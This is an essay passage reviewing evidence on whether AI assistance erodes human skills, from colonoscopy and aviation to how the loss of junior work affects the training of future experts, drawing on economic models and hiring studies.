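It does little harm to lose a skill that nobody will need again. Calculators are the usual example, although the feared loss of skill did not happen. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic operations and problem-solving.

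A calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI can do the whole problem. A calculator is also so reliable that nobody needs to check its multiplication. As long as AI makes mistakes that people must catch, they still need the skill of catching them, and the calculator is a poor guide to what happens when that skill weakens.

AI that makes mistakes may still do more good than the lost skill did. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, which were randomly assigned to use an AI system or not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others, a difference of 4.9 points. If a hospital gained that much whenever its AI was on and lost the Polish study's 6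 points whenever it was off, its overall detection rate would rise if the AI were on for more than 55 per cent of examinations. This calculation treats all adenomas as equally important, which the Japanese figures on cancer give some reason to doubt.

Jason Dominitz, who led the American study, compares the AI to reversing cameras in cars. Drivers may come to depend on the cameras and have more accidents without them, but the cameras may also prevent accidents. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, prefer the phrase "skill reallocation". A doctor whose AI reliably spots growths can spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do next. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish researchers, replying to letters about their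 study, called it "hypothesis-generating".

People can also learn from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service agents were more productive during outages of their AI assistant than they had been before they got it. But in two studies that Shen and Tamkin cite, the gains people made with AI at writing and data science disappeared when they worked without it. The agents had the advantage of seeing good replies and customers' reactions to them many times a day. Someone who asks a chatbot for a finished report may not see the reasoning behind it or the results of using it.

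Most of the experiments were also too short to show what happens over a career. Liu and colleagues, whose sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, say they don't know whether the effects last even a few hours. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, an experiment by Karny and others found neither loss of skill nor learning after AI help. The longer-term evidence is mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems and settings where pupils could use AI more easily with those where it was harder, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. But experienced doctors in Japan did not get worse over three years. That fits the idea that AI does more harm to people who haven't yet learned a skill than to those who have.

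### Practising without the machine

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors have scheduled sessions with the AI off, and that each doctor's performance with and without it be recorded separately.

Aviation has the longest experience of relying on automation, but the evidence that this weakens skills is thinner than one might expect. Pilots kept their physical control skills through four months without any flying, so these skills may need practice least, yet they are the ones pilots practise most often. In a study by Casner and colleagues, 11 of 16 pilots said they sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but none kept up the old way of navigating, where they made the most serious errors.

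Practising fault-finding did not obviously help either. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, and they handled the three failures no better than the others. With so few pilots, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had similarly argued that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should learn general strategies for diagnosing one.

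In the colonoscopy studies, doctors in both Poland and Japan continued to examine some patients without AI. Their unaided detection fell in Poland but held up in Japan, so doing some of the work unaided doesn't guarantee that people will do it as well as before. If detection fell in Poland because doctors had become less attentive, more unaided examinations might not have helped unless somebody was also measuring the results.

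The most useful practice for people who review AI's work is probably to look for unfamiliar errors without help from another AI and then learn what they missed. Errors planted to measure catch rates could also provide this practice. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Similarly, a reviewer who sees too many errors may start to override correct answers. Yin and colleagues' scheme partly avoids this, because the reviewer knows how often the firm plants errors and so has less reason to blame the AI for them.

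## Where will future experts learn to judge?

Nobody yet knows where future experts will learn to judge, because AI can now do much of the routine work that used to teach them. A first-year lawyer who read contracts all day earned money for her firm and learned what a bad clause looks like. If AI reads the contracts more cheaply, the firm saves money by hiring fewer first-years. It will still need experienced lawyers in ten years, but it can hope to hire them from other firms. If every firm does the same, there will be too few experienced lawyers to hire. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the missing junior loop.

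Even before AI, firms had little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a rival can hire the worker once she has them. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, explains that the professions covered the cost of training by charging clients for trainees' work. A law firm could bill a first-year's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI does that work instead, the firm has to pay for the training itself and may still lose her.

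### Who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what this does to a whole economy. People work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert combines her own skill with a fixed set of routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by novices. Each novice works for one expert, picks up her tacit knowledge on the job, and has exactly her level of skill in the next period. Each expert needs more than one novice, so there aren't enough for every expert, and only the best experts get any.

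Suppose a profession has 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert needs four novices. The best 25 experts hire them all, so the whole next generation learns from the top quarter. If AI then does half of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only two novices, and the best 50 experts can hire. All 100 novices still have jobs, but half of them now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th. Those novices will become weaker experts than they would have been, and weaker teachers of the generation after them.

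Output rises at first, because the machines are better than novices at the routine tasks and more experts can work. It then grows more slowly, because fewer people learn the best experts' skills. The table applies Ide's formula to the paper's illustrative numbers, in which machines are twice as productive as novices and the number of novices each expert needs falls from 1.7 to 1.2.

| Periods since AI took over more tasks | Output compared with an economy where it did not |
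|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Whether the early gains outweigh the later losses depends on how much people value the future. Ide proves that there is a single cut-off above which automation reduces total welfare. If people value each year's income 4 per cent less than the previous year's, the change in the table reduces total welfare by more than a sixth. If they value it 5 per cent less, total welfare rises by about 7 per cent. Both figures assume that each period lasts ten years and leave out the cost of the machines. The model therefore shows that automation can do lasting harm, but not whether AI will.

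In the model, novices pay for places with better experts by accepting lower wages. But they start with no money, so their wage can't fall below zero. They can't borrow either, because a lender can't verify what a novice has learned by watching an expert, and can't repossess it if the novice defaults. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places and still can't charge what the places are worth.

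Suppose a top lawyer would earn $40,000 more by using AI than by taking on an unpaid novice, but working for the lawyer would raise the novice's later income by $100,000. Both would gain if the novice paid the lawyer $50,000 for the job. The novice doesn't have $50,000, so the lawyer uses AI.

The result reverses if AI lets the best experts take on enough extra work. If each case needs half as many novices but the expert can run three cases instead of one, she trains more novices than before. New kinds of work for novices have a similar effect. Ide thinks the evidence so far points to fewer junior positions, but nobody has systematically tracked which employers displaced juniors move to.

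Some evidence supports the idea that early mentors matter. Ide cites research by Oyer showing that economists who graduated in weak years started at lower-ranked institutions and did less productive research for years afterwards. The model's assumption that novices learn only beside an expert, and learn everything the expert knows, is much less realistic. In an extension of the model, some routine tasks teach nothing, and automating those does no harm. The harm from automating routine work therefore depends heavily on how much juniors learned from tasks such as resizing adverts or formatting documents.

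### When taking on a trainee still pays

In Ide's account, experts always hire novices, and the harm comes from which experts do the hiring. Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask in *Training in the Age of AI* whether a senior will still want a trainee. In their account, the trainee pays for her training by working for low wages. She can leave at any time with what she has learned, so the senior teaches slowly to give her a reason to stay.

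A simplified version of this bargain, with invented numbers, shows how AI upsets it. A fully trained lawyer produces 100 a year, the trainee works unpaid, and both discount the future continuously at 10 per cent a year. With ten years to go, the trainee will stay only if leaving would earn her no more than 37 a year, because 100 discounted for ten years is 37. A longer apprenticeship gives the senior more years of free work but means starting with a less capable trainee. The most profitable length is ten years, with a trainee who can produce 37 a year at the start, which is 100 divided by e (about 2.72).

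If AI can produce 30 on its own, a trainee who starts at 37 is still useful, and nothing changes. If AI can produce 50, the senior has to bring the trainee up to 50 at the start, which leaves less to teach her later.

| AI alone produces | Trained lawyer produces | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's profit (100 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3.3 | 10 years | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 6.9 years | 94 |
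| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 49 |
| 80 | 150 | 1.9 | 6.3 years | 137 |

Garicano and Rayo consider the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They prove that if this ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e this isn't guaranteed, but training can still be profitable if AI also makes trained people more productive, as in the last row. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) calls this a race between the floor (what AI can do alone) and the ceiling (what a trained person can do with it).

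In the first three rows, the senior's profit hardly changes and then drops quickly. If recruiting and supervising a trainee costs more than half the original profit, the firm stops taking trainees between the second and third rows. A profession could therefore see little change for years and then lose most of its training places after a modest improvement in AI.

The shorter training in the third row isn't bad for the trainee, who reaches full skill in about two years instead of ten. But this assumes the senior could always have taught faster and chose not to. Judgement that comes from seeing many cases through to their results may take ten years to develop, however willing the teacher is.

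### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Nobody can yet measure how well today's juniors will judge in ten years, so economists have counted junior jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in other occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed group and grew by about 10 per cent in the other. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and it came mainly from reduced hiring.

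Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Their employment even rose in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, while young workers' employment fell in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge. This fits the idea that AI complements judgement. It also suggests that firms are paying for skills learned through practice while cutting the jobs in which people learn them.

One rival explanation is that high interest rates made firms cut back, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for exposure to rate increases or leave out technology firms. However, they report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

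Another explanation is that firms hired too many people after the pandemic and then slowed hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. A general slowdown can look like a cut aimed at young workers. Say a firm has 40 workers aged 22 to 25, of whom ten turn 26 each year, and normally replaces them with ten graduates. If it stops hiring at every level for a year, its young workforce shrinks by a quarter and its older workforce barely changes.

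Studies of individual firms help to separate these explanations. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used the résumés of 65 million American workers and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Ide quotes the paper's estimate that junior employment at adopters fell by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. But firms that advertise such jobs may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

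Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, largely avoid this problem. They studied 5,414 firms that stored their code on GitHub before January 2023, when GitHub launched the business version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. These firms review their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed, and they are more likely to buy Copilot at a review. The timing of a firm's review should be unrelated to its hiring plans, so comparing firms with early and late reviews works much like an experiment.

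Firms that adopted Copilot because their review came up hired 29 per cent fewer technical staff a year later, about 39 people a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, but the people hired had about 1.3 more years of experience. Firms did not lose or dismiss more staff. This is good evidence that AI reduces junior hiring in programming. A general hiring freeze can't explain the fall, because hiring of non-technical staff such as accountants did not drop after the reviews.

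The rival explanations account for much of the fall in hiring. Even at firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of staff between the start of 2022 and the end of 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the wider slowdown. But their data end in mid-2025, before most businesses had AI agents that can complete whole tasks, so AI's effect may be larger now.

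Juniors whom large firms turn away may find work elsewhere. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop counts as employed, even though she isn't learning to judge code.

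The newest hiring figures are mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the recruitment site Indeed had 7.5 per cent fewer entry-level advertisements than a year before and 14.7 per cent more senior ones. Nearly a third of applications for the entry-level jobs came from people with more than ten years' experience. Yet in spring 2026 the typical American employer planned to hire 5.6 per cent more new graduates.

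### Replacing the routine work

Several people have proposed teaching judgement directly instead of leaving people to pick it up through routine work. Marc Lewis, dean of the School of Communication Arts, argues in Creative Salon's *We automated our apprenticeship. Now someone has to rebuild it* (2026) that juniors in advertising learned mainly from hearing why their work was bad. He would have a junior reject six of seven options made by AI, giving reasons a client would accept, and then argue with her about them. The software developer Addy Osmani suggests exercises that programmers can do alone in *Earning taste and judgment* (2026), including reading far more code than they generate and writing down every mistake an AI makes.

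Nobody seems to have tested whether rejecting AI's work produces good judges. The closest evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which two programmers learned well by asking the AI about the code it had written. The argument with the senior is probably the part that matters, since a junior working alone could reject the wrong options for years without finding out. Ide cites a study in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But a senior's time is expensive, and Lewis admits that his exercises produce nothing a firm can bill for, so even if they replace the lessons in routine work, they don't replace the income that paid for those lessons.

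Simulated practice can give trainees quick feedback on decisions whose results normally take years to appear. A trainee investor could decide on deals from 2015 and learn the same afternoon how they turned out. AI forecasters already practise on past events in this way, but there seems to be no test of whether it improves human professionals' judgement. *AI Technicians* (2025) describes a US Army course built on realistic projects, in which trainees review one another's code against a scoring guide. For later groups, the organisers picked people who were more likely to succeed, so even excellent results wouldn't show that the training worked. Aviation has long used simulators, but practising fault-finding did not clearly help the airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' small study.

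A firm could also reserve some work for juniors to do without AI. The evidence for this is better, because beginners in experiments learned more when they worked things out themselves. But none of those experiments followed people long enough to see whether they developed good judgement.

Catrinescu's model suggests that a firm would have to set aside for juniors some of the tasks that AI can't yet do. In the model, people become experts only by practising on such tasks and being responsible for the results. As AI improves, fewer of these tasks remain, so juniors have to start on hard cases instead of working up to them. In the baseline simulation, a firm that doesn't set these tasks aside loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5 per cent by 2035, but 9 per cent by 2050. The model assumes that managers look three years ahead, so they have no reason to act in time.

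In the same simulation, junior hiring recovers after 2027 as juniors with AI take over work that seniors used to do. If that is right, more junior jobs wouldn't mean firms were training experts again. These dates depend on how fast AI absorbs experts' tacit knowledge, which Catrinescu says nobody has measured.

Governments could pay for the training that firms won't. Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that come with good mentors, or taxing some uses of AI that automate entry-level work. Silicon Continent cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after their training, as Kellogg Insight suggests. These schemes address the incentive to train, but it is hard to certify that someone has learned to judge.

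### Could AI shorten the training?

The old apprenticeship was slow, and AI might teach people faster. Lewis, who worries about the loss of junior work, also thinks that nobody needs three years of resizing adverts to learn what balance is. In a trial described in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, and in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made them complete the reasoning themselves instead of giving them the answers. The researchers tested them straight after the lessons, so the gain may not have lasted. Some evidence also comes from work, where an AI assistant helped new customer-service agents catch up with more experienced ones much sooner.

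In Ide's model, the main obstacle is that the best experts can teach only a few people. An AI tutor that could pass on tacit knowledge would remove this obstacle, a possibility Ide raises but doesn't model. The small AI model that learned which social-science ideas leading journals accept shows how such a tutor might work. A beginner could judge thousands of pitches and find out at once which ones the journals had accepted, which is far more feedback than most editors ever get.

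But that model was also better than the editors at the task. An AI that knows enough to teach a kind of judgement can probably exercise it too, so AI tutoring may work best for skills that employers least need people to have. It would help least with unrecorded knowledge, such as which hospital colleagues will quietly block a new system. Juniors can still learn that only by working with people who know it.
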